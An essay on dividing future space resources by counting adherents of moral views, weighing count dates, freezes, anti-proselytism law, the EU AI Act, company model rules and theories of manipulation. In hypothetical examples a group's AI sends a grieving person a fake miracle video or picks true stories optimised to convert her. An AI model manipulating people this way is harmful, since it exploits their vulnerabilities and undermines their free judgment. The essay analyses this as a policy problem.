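Suppose officials announce in 2027 that shares will follow the number of adherents each group had on 1 January 2020. Missionaries can't change those numbers, so new converts wouldn't increase any group's share, and rival groups have no reason to spend anything on winning them.

The groups would argue about the date instead. Iceland's national church has been shrinking since 1990, so its leaders would want a date around then, and its rivals would want the latest possible date. In the example with 100 people, suppose the worshippers had 55 adherents in 2000 and 45 in 2020, the hedonists had the rest, and officials will pick one of those two years. Their choice decides which group gets ten of the units. If each side's chance of getting its way is proportional to what it spends on lobbying, then in the contest model each spends 2.5 units. The total loss of 5 is a quarter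 of what the two groups would lose by competing for 40 undecided people, and they could avoid it by agreeing on a year in between.

Using a past date also requires a reliable record of what people believed then. The French and American censuses don't record people's religion, let alone their views on the best use of a galaxy. If officials had to ask people in 2027 what they believed in 2020, each answer would be a new declaration worth 2.5 galaxies, and a group could buy it or obtain it by threats, as it could any other declaration.

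Besides, counting adherents as of a past date only works if groups don't expect it. Writers already publicly discuss how to divide space. If groups expect officials to choose a date shortly before the announcement, any month from now on might be the one that counts, so they have reason to start recruiting now.

### A date in the future

Announcing the date in advance would give everyone fair warning, but missionaries would then have a deadline to work toward. Two groups competing for 40 people would still spend 10 units each, but they would spend them sooner. In the follow-up experiments, most of the effect of a conversation with an AI wore off within a year. Groups would therefore probably save much of their money for the final weeks, when undecided people would have the least time to think.

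Short notice of the date would limit how much groups could prepare, but it would favour whichever group already had missionaries, chatbots and money. Twenty years' notice would give people time to hear both sides properly, but groups could also use that time to have children and raise them as adherents.

An unannounced date would make last-minute recruiting harder. The organisers could count adherents every month for ten years and then draw one of the 120 counts in a public lottery, so nobody would know the date early enough to leak it.

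The lottery would make sham adherents more expensive. Suppose people will register under another view for $80 a year. With a known date, a group pays each of them once. With the lottery, it has to pay each of them for ten years, or $800, to be sure that they count. Each still brings in 2.5 galaxies, so the price per galaxy rises from $32 to $320, which somebody would surely still be willing to pay.

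A lottery also favours persuasion that lasts. A change of mind that wears off after six months affects about six of the 120 counts, while one that lasts for decades could affect them all. Good arguments may have a lasting effect, but so may a childhood in a closed community or a rule that members must shun anyone who leaves. Groups that persuade people honestly wouldn't necessarily spend less in total, because although each monthly count is worth only a 120th of the pool, there are 120 counts to compete for.

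### If someone might reopen the count

So far, the frozen count has stayed frozen. Now suppose the groups see a probability q that a later government will throw out the old figures and count again. If one group spends x on persuasion and the other spends y, the first expects to gain

q × V × x / (x + y) − x

This is the original contest with a prize of qV instead of V, so each side spends qV / 4. With V = 40 and q = 0.25, spending falls from 10 units a side to 2.5. Spending falls to zero only if nobody thinks the count could be reopened.

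Even this reduction may not happen, because it assumes that the groups could afford their full 10 units without a freeze. At the real scale, they would run out of money much sooner. Suppose each of two groups can raise $1 trillion and values a galaxy at $1 million. A contested pool of eight billion galaxies is then worth $8,000 trillion to each, so without a freeze each would want to spend a quarter of that, or $2,000 trillion. A freeze with q = 0.25 would reduce this to $500 trillion, so both groups would still spend all the money they had. They would spend less only if the chance of reopening fell below one in 2,000.

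Recruiting can also make a new count more likely. Suppose a freeze gives worshippers and hedonists 50 units each, and the worshippers then grow to 80 people out of 100. They would gain 30 units from a recount, could outvote its opponents, and could truthfully complain that the old figures were out of date.

### Freezes that governments have tried

The negotiators who ended the Thirty Years War in 1648 had to decide which churches, monasteries and rights of worship belonged to Catholics and which to Protestants. The fighting had repeatedly changed who held them. Protestants wanted to go back to 1618, before the Catholic victories early in the war, while Catholics preferred a date in the late 1620s, when they held much more. They compromised on 1624. Broadly, whoever had held church property on 1 January of that year kept it or got it back, and communities that had worshipped publicly during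 the year could continue. The Habsburg emperor kept most of his own lands out of the arrangement, so it did little for Protestants in Austria and Bohemia.

The 1624 rule took away most of the reward for converting a prince. When Augustus the Strong, the elector of Saxony, converted to Catholicism in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran. The Holy Roman Empire lasted until 1806 without another general war over religion.

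Powerful states could still override the date. France had introduced Catholic worship in occupied parts of the Rhineland, and a clause in the 1697 Treaty of Ryswick allowed that worship to continue regardless of the situation in 1624. Protestants complained about the clause for decades. The rule also gave little protection to people whose faith had no public standing in 1624. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered the Protestants in his territory to leave, and about 20,000 did. The peace had promised people in their position at least three years to leave, but he gave those without property eight days.

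Lebanon's 1932 census found a narrow Christian majority, partly because it counted many emigrants, most of whom were Christian. Political leaders used its results to divide power at independence in 1943. By convention, the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim, and parliament would have six Christian members for every five Muslims. Lebanon has never held another full census, because the groups that expected to lose from one could veto it.

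The arrangement let Lebanon's communities govern together for about thirty years, apart from a short conflict in 1958. But Muslims came to outnumber Christians, and their demand for a larger share helped cause the civil war that began in 1975, as did the presence of armed Palestinian groups and interference by neighbouring states. The war killed more than 100,000 people. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end it, split parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and moved some of the president's powers to the cabinet. It changed the shares without a new count, and the new shares did not match the population either.

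Because the shares are so sensitive, Lebanese politicians also fight over who belongs to the population. A Lebanese woman who marries a foreigner can't pass her citizenship to their children, and the law's defenders often argue that changing it would upset the balance between religions.

India froze each state's share of parliamentary seats so that states would not lose power by having fewer babies. Its constitution gives states seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to population. In 1976 parliament froze the allocation at the 1971 census figures, and in 2001 it extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. Surya and Sriram (2026) explain in *Issues for Consideration* that the extension was meant to encourage state governments to stabilise their populations.

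The freeze protected the seats of states that curbed population growth. Surya and Sriram calculate that if a chamber of about the same size were reapportioned using the 2011 census, Tamil Nadu would fall from 39 seats to 32 and Kerala from 20 to 15, while Uttar Pradesh would rise from 80 to 89. It is harder to say whether the freeze slowed population growth, because birth rates also fall when girls stay in school and fewer infants die. The freeze has also left voters in fast-growing states with less representation per person. In 2011 Rajasthan had one member for every 2.7 million people, and Kerala had one for every 1.7 million.

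With the next census due in early 2027, the freeze was about to run out. In April 2026 the government introduced bills to reallocate seats using the 2011 figures, but they didn't get enough votes in the Lok Sabha, according to Tripathi, a constitutional lawyer at the think tank Vidhi. Southern states had long argued that they shouldn't lose seats for slowing their population growth (Hindustan Times, *The population politics behind the 1976 freeze*, 2026).

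In the first week of December, both houses passed a different version of the amendment. It gives every state 50% more seats, which leaves their shares unchanged, and freezes the allocation until 2051, according to Wankhade's *Rajya Sabha passes Constitutional amendment to raise Lok Sabha strength to 850*. At least half of the state legislatures still have to approve the expansion, but this is widely considered a formality, according to The Express Tribune's *India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map* (2026). One committee recommended a much longer freeze of 100 years, according to LiveLaw's *Why Justice Kurian Joseph Committee Recommended 100-Year Freeze On Lok Sabha Seats* (2026).

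India has kept its 1971 shares for half a century, but each extension has made an update harder to accept. Updating the shares in 1981 would have moved only a few seats, but in 2026 Kerala would have lost a quarter of its members. The parties also disagree about constituency boundaries, which the new law allows officials to redraw within each state. The opposition accuses the governing party of using this to its own advantage, which the government denies.

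People have learned to expect updates to the records behind American farm subsidies. Since 1996, the US government has based many payments on what a farm grew in the past, now recorded as its "base acres", so that a farmer can't increase the payment by planting more of a subsidised crop. But in 2002 Congress let landowners update their base acres using their plantings from 1998 to 2001. In 2014 it let them reassign the acres among crops according to more recent plantings, and in 2025 it allowed up to 30 million new base acres.

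A farmer who has watched this happen has some reason to plant a subsidised crop now, in case this year's planting counts later. If a base acre brings in $40 a year and she sees a one-in-four chance of an update, a planting that would earn her the acre is worth an extra $10 for each year the new payments would last. Farmers also respond to crop prices, so it is hard to know how many plant for this reason. But Congress has weakened its promise that new plantings won't matter, and a government that recounted adherents even once would weaken its promise that new converts won't matter.

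### People whom a frozen count leaves out

About 130 million people are born each year. A count date of 1 January 2020 would already exclude the roughly 900 million born since then, and in a long future it would exclude almost everyone who ever lives. Those excluded might inherit some say from their parents, but only within the views their parents' generation happened to hold.

A freeze could also make a temporary mood permanent if the count came just after a war, a scandal or a successful advertising campaign. For example, a worldwide count at the height of Iceland's Zuist protest would have permanently given some 7,750 galaxies to the gods of ancient Sumer, though their religion had no registered members eleven years later.

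Even if nobody left or joined a view, its adherents might come to disagree about what it requires. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland joined another church. Fewer than thirty ministers, out of more than a thousand, refused and claimed to be the true Free Church. In 1904 Britain's highest court gave them all of the Free Church's property because they had kept to its founders' doctrines. They had far more buildings than they could use, and the next year Parliament had to pass a law to divide the property. Trustees who held ten billion galaxies for "worship" could face the same dispute, with nobody above them to correct the result.

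### Settle early or wait?

Some of these objections would be much weaker if people waited to divide anything until they understood more. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that certain bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

In the essay's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with one. If each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000, so both should agree to it. But if either country's chance of winning rose above about 92%, it would refuse the split.

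Groups in a conversion race could face a similar choice. Suppose the worshippers and hedonists know that one of them will soon get software that cuts its cost of persuasion to a third of its rival's, but not which one. After subtracting its spending on persuasion, the group with the software would keep 22.5 units from the pool of 40, and the other would keep 2.5. Each group can therefore expect 12.5. A freeze that divided the undecided people evenly would give each group 20, so both should accept it before the software arrives. Afterward, the group that got the software would do better by refusing.

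People might bind themselves to deals before they are wise enough to judge them. Forethought compares them to children, whom the law stops from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts. Someone who can't imagine wanting more than they have might sign away a galaxy and later think of many uses for it. The essay suggests safeguards, such as barring anyone from committing more than a tenth of their eventual claim, or letting a future AI cancel agreements that were badly conceived from the start. It concludes that allowing some early deals would be better than allowing none.

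William MacAskill puts more weight on keeping options open. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, he argues that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them, and he says nobody is yet wise enough to settle how space resources should be used. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that the earth belongs to the living generation and that every law should expire after 19 years. His more practical example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

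A century's delay would lose a few hundred galaxies out of 20 billion, since the expansion of the universe carries only a few out of reach each year. Delay can also weaken the race, because until somebody adopts a headcount rule, q is the chance that anyone ever will, and most people today would put it very low.

But a temporary division restarts the race, because a headcount that can be repeated always rewards recruiting. If shares expire after 20 years and a fresh count replaces them, q is close to 1, and the race returns in full before every renewal. Forethought similarly warns that when great powers know their treaty will soon expire, they may race for the strongest bargaining position, and the treaty may collapse early.

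It may be possible to allow corrections without promising a recount. India's new law changes the size of parliament and the boundaries of constituencies but leaves each state's share unchanged. Future assemblies could likewise review what trustees may do with their galaxies, or replace the headcount rule with a better one. But the groups would have to believe that a recount was ruled out, and a group that had grown to 80% of the population would certainly propose one.

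I would therefore trust an early agreement on the rule, made while few people know how they would fare under it, more than an early division of the galaxies.

### Dividing the future in stages

One compromise is to hand out resources a little at a time. In its supplement on space governance, the AI Futures Project floats the idea of distributing a tenth of space resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. If the first tenth went to a view that people later abandoned, nine-tenths would still be left.

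One critic of the project's plans would divide space by distance instead. People would first allocate everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth, then extend the boundary by another 1,000 light-years in each later round. This would put off nearly all of the important decisions. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so people wouldn't allocate it until around the 2,500th round. By contrast, a tenth of everything is two billion galaxies, still a great deal to decide at once.

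Staging lowers the stakes of each count but may not reduce total spending. With ten equal rounds, the contested pool in the example is worth 4 units per round instead of 40, and each side spends 1 unit per round instead of 10 at once, so each still spends 10 in total. If converts pass their new view on to their children, a conversion today may also count in every later round, so groups would compete almost as hard for the first tenth as for the whole.

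Later rounds also reward births. Suppose two views start with equal numbers, and the ratio of the first to the second rises by 1% a year because its adherents have larger families. The first view would have 73% of the people after a century, and more than 99.99% after a millennium. The third tenth of the universe would go almost entirely to the view whose adherents had the most children, provided that the children kept their parents' view.

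Copying minds could be much faster. If a person could exist as software, 33 doublings would turn one adherent into more than eight billion. Counting all exact copies as one person would stop the crudest version of this, but copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. After a century apart, two of them might be no more alike than siblings. A group could also create new minds that weren't copies of anyone and raise them to agree with it.

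The organisers could instead fix the number of votes at the first count and let people pass them on. A couple with two votes and four children would leave each child half a vote, and a person who made a million copies would leave each copy a millionth of a vote. Nobody could gain votes by multiplying, though missionaries would still have a reason to convert the heirs. But people would no longer count equally. A child with three siblings would have half the say of a child with one, much as a voter in Rajasthan has about 60% of the say of a voter in Kerala.

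## Can the way people form beliefs be protected?

A count date limits when groups can usefully compete for converts. Another response is to limit how they compete, so that worshippers and hedonists can argue as much as they like but can't threaten, bribe or trick anyone. Courts have enforced such limits on missionaries for decades, and lawmakers and AI companies have recently started writing them for AI systems.

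### Missionaries in court

Article 18(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, bans coercion that would impair people's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice. The UN committee that monitors the treaty counts threats of force as coercion, along with policies that push people towards a religion by restricting their access to schools, medical care or jobs. The committee also interprets "belief" to include atheism and other non-religious views, so a hedonist should have the same protection as a worshipper. A government that let landlords evict hedonists unless they registered as worshippers would be failing in its duty under the treaty. The treaty gives much less guidance about bribes and tricks.

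The European Court of Human Rights faced a subtler case in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman from Crete, had become a Jehovah's Witness in 1936, and the police had arrested him more than sixty times since. In March 1986 he and his wife called on a Mrs Kyriakaki and talked to her for ten or fifteen minutes about pacifism, the Bible and Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister shot dead two days before. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police. She later testified that she hadn't understood much of what the couple said and that it hadn't affected her beliefs.

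A Greek law from the dictatorship of the 1930s made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. The Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis partly because he had analysed Scripture skilfully and Mrs Kyriakaki didn't know enough doctrine to challenge him. By that reasoning, a missionary with better arguments is more likely to be breaking the law. One appeal judge disagreed with the conviction because Mrs Kyriakaki, as a cantor's wife, was not inexperienced in Orthodox doctrine.

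The judges in Strasbourg ruled for Kokkinakis by six votes to three. They reasoned that the freedom to change religion would mean little if nobody could try to convince a neighbour. Religious freedom protects bearing witness, they said, but not "improper proselytism", such as offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or using violence or brainwashing. Greece could punish these, but its courts had merely repeated the statute's wording without explaining what Kokkinakis had done wrong. The judges let the statute stand and declined to define improper proselytism any further.

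Five years later the court applied the distinction to soldiers and civilians. *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) concerned three Pentecostal officers in the Greek air force who had tried to convert men of lower rank. One airman felt obliged to join in about seven religious discussions because the officers were his superiors. Another counted some eighty conversations and said they bothered him, although the officers were always polite. The court found no evidence of threats or inducements. It still upheld the officers' convictions for approaching the airmen, because an airman can't easily walk away from a superior, and talk that would be harmless between civilians may amount to harassment in a barracks.

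A third airman, Nikolaos Kafkas, testified that he had started the conversations himself and felt no pressure, but his father said the opposite. The Greek courts believed the father, and the Strasbourg judges deferred to them, concluding that Kafkas must have felt constrained to some extent. Perhaps he did, but overruling a convert's own account of why he converted is a serious step for a court.

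The civilians had no such protection. Two of the officers had repeatedly urged a Mrs Zounara to join their church while her marriage was breaking down, and told her that the devil possessed her and her children. She developed psychological problems. The judges found no improper pressure, partly because she had sought the officers out and had eventually cut off contact, so they ruled that Greece had violated the officers' rights by convicting them for trying to convert her.

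The two cases give strong protection against people who hold power over the listener, but rather little against people who exploit grief or fear. A criminal court may not be able to do more. Mrs Zounara was plainly distressed, but proving that the officers had chosen their words to exploit her distress would have been much harder than proving their rank.

### When the majority enforces the rules

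A government that polices conversion usually has its own preferred religion. According to figures Kokkinakis gave the court, Greek police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and the courts convicted 208 of them. A missionary could therefore spend a night in a cell, as Kokkinakis and his wife did, even though a conviction was unlikely.

India has gone much further. Odisha passed the first state "anti-conversion" law in 1967, and 13 of the 28 states had one by 2026, according to the head of a US government commission quoted in Dawn's *US religious freedom commission calls for designating India*. The laws forbid conversion by force, fraud or "allurement", which sounds much like improper proselytism. But Johari (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Relief*, points out that Uttar Pradesh defines allurement broadly enough to include gifts, education and a better lifestyle. Free places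 for poor Hindu children at a church school could fall under that definition.

Johari also objects that converts have to notify the authorities before changing religion, and that an accused person has to prove that a conversion was lawful. In Rajasthan, a magistrate also holds an inquiry, invites objections and puts the convert's personal details on public notice, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Rajasthan Prohibition of Unlawful Conversion of Religion Bill, 2025*. Under these rules, even a sincere believer who fears their family or neighbours has good reason not to convert.

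Rajasthan's law also treats the two directions of conversion differently. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, but a return to one's "ancestral religion" doesn't count as conversion, according to ThePrint. A Hindu organisation could therefore offer a Christian with Hindu ancestors a job for converting, while a church that made the same offer to a Hindu would risk prosecution. In the contest model, if a law made conversion three times as expensive for one side as for the other, the favoured side would get three-quarters of the contested pool.

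Supporters say anti-conversion laws protect vulnerable people from forced conversion. Some accusations, if true, are serious. In the first reported case under Maharashtra's 2026 law, police accused a 22-year-old man of pressuring his partner, who was a minor, to adopt his religion. The evidence of a widespread problem is much weaker. A Maharashtra minister claimed his department had more than 100,000 complaints about "love jihad", the supposed use of romance to convert people, but Suryawanshi (2026) reports in *Maharashtra's anti-conversion law* that the department's committee apparently found no complaints of forced conversion.

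Challenges to these laws have been pending in India's Supreme Court since 2020. The petitions had come up thirteen times by January 2026, according to SabrangIndia's *Hearing in batch of CJP led petitions challenging state anti conversion*, and requests to suspend the harshest provisions had been pending since April 2025. On 2 February the court referred the challenges to a three-judge bench (Catholic Connect's *Supreme Court Refers Challenge to Anti-Conversion Laws to Three-Judge Bench* (2026)). In late October it added another challenge, to Chhattisgarh's new law (Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court issues notice on plea against Chhattisgarh anti-conservation law* (2026)).

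Politicians find the laws hard to repeal, too. Karnataka's cabinet decided to scrap the state's law in June 2023, but it was still in force in late November 2026. *Congress dilemma over Karnataka’s anti-conversion Act* (Hirehalli, 2026) describes a government under pressure from minorities who want it to keep its promise and from a Hindu organisation warning it not to.

A census of moral views would need rules that are harder to abuse. They could apply equally to conversions in every direction, leave the burden of proof with the accuser, and let only the convert complain. The last rule would have prevented a case in Uttar Pradesh that began when an official of a Hindu organisation alleged a mass conversion of 80 to 90 people. The Supreme Court quashed the case in October 2025 because he had no right to complain under the law in force when he did so, but the state had already amended the law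 in 2024 to let anyone complain. The rule would also protect successful fraud, because the dentist who sincerely believes in a fake miracle won't report it to the police.

### Rules for AI systems

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm to that person or others, or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

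Suppose the worshippers' chatbot shows the dentist a fake video of a miracle, and she registers as a worshipper. The technique is deceptive and she would otherwise have stayed a hedonist, but it is unclear whether she has suffered significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions health and financial interests, and she is as healthy and rich as before. A court might count the 2.5 galaxies as a financial loss, either to her or to the other hedonists, but there is no precedent for valuing a galaxy. The next paragraph of the Act bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but that list doesn't include grief. Neither provision applies to a preacher who uses no AI.

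The rules that AI companies publish for their models don't require proof of harm. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It may not bribe people or exploit their psychological weaknesses. Under the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them.

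These honesty rules apply to what Claude asserts on its own behalf. If a worshipper asks it to write a persuasive sermon, Anthropic wants it to weigh the likely harms and benefits, as with any other request. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, were more specific about politics. Under them, a model could write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. It isn't obvious whether a preference for worship over pleasure would count as a political view.

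The companies have disagreed about how dangerous persuasion is. In 2025 OpenAI removed it from the list of capabilities it tracks as possible sources of severe harm, and chose to handle it through rules on use. A few months later Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own list. Companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like, and the documents don't restrain a sect that downloads a model and retrains it. Governments would have to enforce a ban covering every group's software, and they would face all the temptations that India's states have faced.

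### A true message chosen for one listener

Lies and threats are fairly easy to recognise. It is harder to judge an AI that says only true things but chooses the ones most likely to persuade. Suppose the worshippers' AI has 500 truthful messages to choose from. It finds in the dentist's old posts that her mother died alone in a hospital. It predicts that the best argument for worship has a 2% chance of converting her, while a true story about a choir that sings to dying patients has a 9% chance. It sends her the story, and she becomes a worshipper. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and this message is manipulative on some of their accounts but not on others.

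Cass Sunstein (2016), a legal scholar, considers an attempt to influence someone manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. By this standard, whether the AI manipulated the dentist depends on how she responds. If she cries and registers within the hour, it probably did. If she thinks about the same story for a month and talks it over with friends, the AI doesn't seem to have bypassed her reflection.

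In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as closer to trickery. A manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulator's own standards for what that person should believe, want or feel. A worshipper who told the dentist about the choir would not be manipulating her if he thought the comfort of the dying mattered greatly to how people should use galaxies, but a cynic who thought it irrelevant would be. The AI may have no opinion about what she ought to feel, and then this account gives no clear answer unless it is applied to the people who deployed the AI.

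Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits someone's vulnerabilities. The AI's message qualifies, because the dentist doesn't know that the AI picked the story for her or why. Yet friends also choose their words to suit the listener without saying so, and people usually don't mind. The account suggests that telling her would be a simple remedy, but some people would find the story just as moving after reading a notice that software had selected it.

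Michael Klenk, building on work by Moti Gorin, argues that people are manipulative when they don't care whether their influence reveals good reasons to the other person, even if they hide nothing. This account fits the AI best. It chose the story because it had a 9% chance of working, and it would have sent a story about a football match if that had scored 10%. A friend who told the dentist about the choir because it seemed important to her would have done nothing wrong, even in the same words.

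Klenk's account also gives regulators something to inspect. A human missionary's motives are hard to prove, but an AI system's developers often have a record of what they trained it to maximise. If the worshippers trained theirs to maximise registrations, an inspector could find out without reading its conversations. But Klenk's account would also condemn a great deal of ordinary advertising and campaigning. In a conversion race, nearly every group would train its missionaries, human or AI, to pursue much the same goal.

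A true message can also mislead by what it leaves out. If ten facts bear on the choice between worship and pleasure, five on each side, an AI that tells the dentist only the five that favour worship gives her a lopsided picture. Regulators could address this without settling what counts as manipulation, by letting the hedonists' AI answer any message from the worshippers' AI before she registers. The hedonists' AI might point out that a choir can comfort the dying without filling a galaxy with worship. Both messages would still be optimised to persuade her, but she would at least hear from both sides.

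In the 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Wei Dai wrote that a sane civilisation would already have a great many people working out what counts as manipulation and how groups could enforce agreements against it. Dai thought almost nobody was doing this. Christiano agreed that the problem was surprisingly neglected. He thought bad deliberation and misaligned AI put comparable amounts of value at risk, but guessed that bad deliberation received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. More people study manipulation by AI now than in 2021, and some AI companies test for it. But the experiments mostly measure how far people's opinions move, and a large shift doesn't prove manipulation, because a good argument can also cause one.

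Christiano hoped to keep competition from distorting people's thinking by having each person's AI systems compete for resources and keep that person safe, while the person took as long as they liked to decide how to use the resources. He admitted that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into this plan, because talking to other people is both how we think and how we compete. A headcount rule makes this problem worse by giving both groups a reason to interfere with the dentist's thinking.

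### Secret declarations

If officials make sure nobody can find out what a person declared, they can weaken threats and bribes without investigating anyone's motives. A landlord can't punish tenants for a declaration he can't discover, and a sect can't be sure that the people it paid declared for it.

Chile offers good evidence that this works. Until 1958, each Chilean party printed and distributed its own ballot papers, so a landowner could hand his workers a ballot and see that they cast it. Many of these workers, called *inquilinos*, received a house and a plot of land on the estate as part of their pay, so a worker who lost his job would also lose his home. The 1958 reform replaced the parties' papers with a single official ballot that people marked in private.

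Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, compared voting in different parts of Chile before and after the ballot became secret. Before the reform, the right-wing parties that landowners favoured did much better in places with more *inquilinos*. Afterwards this difference disappeared, so much of the earlier support was apparently conformity. Rural Chile was changing in other ways too, but those changes don't easily explain why the difference disappeared when the ballot became secret.

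A census of moral views could copy the Chilean ballot, but letting people answer in private is not enough to keep their answers secret. If all thirty people in a hamlet depend on one landlord and the published figures show 29 worshippers, he knows that somebody disobeyed him and may punish everyone. Officials should therefore publish totals only for large areas. People who declare their views online may also be watched as they do it. Estonia lets online voters vote again and counts only the last vote, so someone who votes under pressure can change their vote later in private.

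The use of the galaxies would have to be anonymous as well. If each person were publicly given 2.5 galaxies and later had them filled with worship, everyone could see what that person had chosen. Secret declarations are therefore easier to combine with a pooled count than with personal endowments. In a pooled count, officials add up the declarations and give each view a share based on its total. Secrecy would also stop the worshippers from promising each convert a private galaxy, because they couldn't tell who had converted. Iceland's Zuists could promise refunds only because the state registered people's membership.

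Some bribes would work even if declarations were secret. Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter found in *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity* (2012) that party agents in Paraguay offered money to people who tend to return favours, presumably because they would keep their word even in a voting booth. Suppose a sect pays people $80 each to register and only one in four actually does. Each real declaration then costs $320, or $128 per galaxy, which is four times the price without secrecy but hardly prohibitive. People who cared little about distant galaxies might keep the bargain because they had no reason to break it.

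Secrecy doesn't protect against deception, because the deceived dentist is sincere and would declare for worship in private too. It may even help whoever deceived her. If thousands of people in one city switched to worship in the week after a fake video appeared, investigators would need to know who they were to question them. India's rules on public notice and Chile's secret ballot address the same difficulty in opposite ways. Chile's approach seems better, because it is easier to use threats and bribes than to police mistakes.

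### Leaving, and promising never to leave

The Strasbourg judges relied partly on the fact that Mrs Zounara had been able to walk away. A right of exit is attractive because it spares officials from having to judge a group's methods. If members can leave whenever they like, those who remain have presumably chosen to. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter suggested adding exit rights to the scenario's bans on slavery and torture, and thought a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define.

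The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has defended freedom to leave as individuals' main protection against their communities. Susan Moller Okin replied that it does little for people who can't realistically use it, such as girls whose communities give them little schooling and marry them off early. Members may also have to leave everything behind. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court refused several expelled Hutterites any share of their Manitoba colony's assets. Hutterites are a Christian group that owns its property in common, and the colony had expelled these members after they joined another church.

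A group loses 2.5 galaxies for each member who leaves before a count, so it has a strong reason to make leaving difficult. A useful right to leave would let people take their share of the future with them, guarantee them somewhere to live, and give them enough contact with outsiders to know what they would be leaving for. These protections would be much harder to provide in space. If the nearest settlement that would accept a dissenter is ten light-years away, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need a century to reach it.

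Some people will want to make sure they never leave their religion, and may tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful. The UN Human Rights Committee reads freedom of religion as including the right to replace one's religion, but it isn't clear whether someone may choose to give up that right. Mill thought people shouldn't be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the right to give it up. Permanently instructing an AI to filter out every doubt comes fairly close to giving up one's freedom in this way.

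But a complete ban on self-binding would go too far. People make wedding vows, join monasteries and stay away from friends who encourage them to drink. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from online betting for six months, a year or five years, and they can't change their minds until the period ends. An assistant could similarly block challenges to a believer's faith for a few years at a time, then let them through so the believer could decide whether to renew. Another commenter on *AI 2040* proposed a weaker rule, under which people could make permanent commitments only if they understood to some degree what they were giving up.

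The timing of renewals would matter if shares depended on a count at a known date. A group could ask all its members to bind themselves for five years just before the count. Officials might require every arrangement to lapse for the year before the count, but this would give rival missionaries a year to reach everybody at once. Children make the problem worse because they haven't chosen the arrangement. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about 14, although one justice objected that nobody had asked most of the children. A minimum age for permanent or long-term binding seems easy to defend, though parents would still choose most of what a child heard before that age.

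### Governments that control what people believe

Someone has to enforce all of these protections, and the government is often the worst offender. A dictator could run the census, fill in everyone's forms and report that they are all devoted to the nation's glory. Foreign observers and secret ballots might prevent this. But if the dictator had controlled every school, newspaper and AI assistant for thirty years, many people would sincerely declare the official view, and a secret ballot wouldn't help.

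The other countries could refuse to count people who had no chance to form a view freely. That would punish the dictator's victims and give everyone else a motive to classify more people as unfree. Excluding a country of 1.4 billion would raise the share of each of the remaining 6.6 billion people from 2.5 galaxies to about three. The officials who decided which countries were unfree would control the largest transfer of resources in history.

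It would be better to put those people's 3.5 billion galaxies in trust until they had spent, say, twenty years with free access to other views and could declare their beliefs in secret. The dictator would gain nothing from indoctrinating them, and nobody else would gain from calling them unfree. But the dictator would have to accept this arrangement, and one with nuclear weapons or advanced AI might prefer to bargain for the galaxies directly.

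## Should recent converts count for less?

A convert discount depends only on when someone changed their mind, which officials can sometimes find out even if they never learn why. A recent convert counts as less than one person toward the new view's total, and their weight rises over time until it reaches one.

In the simplest version, the weight rises in a straight line for 20 years. Someone who converted t years before the count then adds

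w = t / 20

up to a maximum of 1. A hedonist who became a worshipper five years before the count adds a quarter of a person to worship, or about 0.6 galaxies instead of 2.5. One who converted a week before the count adds about a thousandth of a person, though even that comes to some 240 million stars.

Last-minute campaigns therefore gain much less. Suppose 40 people are open to persuasion, half of them worshippers and half hedonists, and both groups campaign five years before the count. Each convert is worth a quarter as much as before, so in the contest model each group spends 2.5 units instead of 10. But converts won 20 years before the count keep their full value.

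At the real scale, groups might not spend any less. With the same $1 trillion budgets, they would hold money back only if a convert's weight fell below one two-thousandth, which happens about four days before the count. Until then, the discount mainly gives them a reason to spend sooner.

### Where does the missing weight go?

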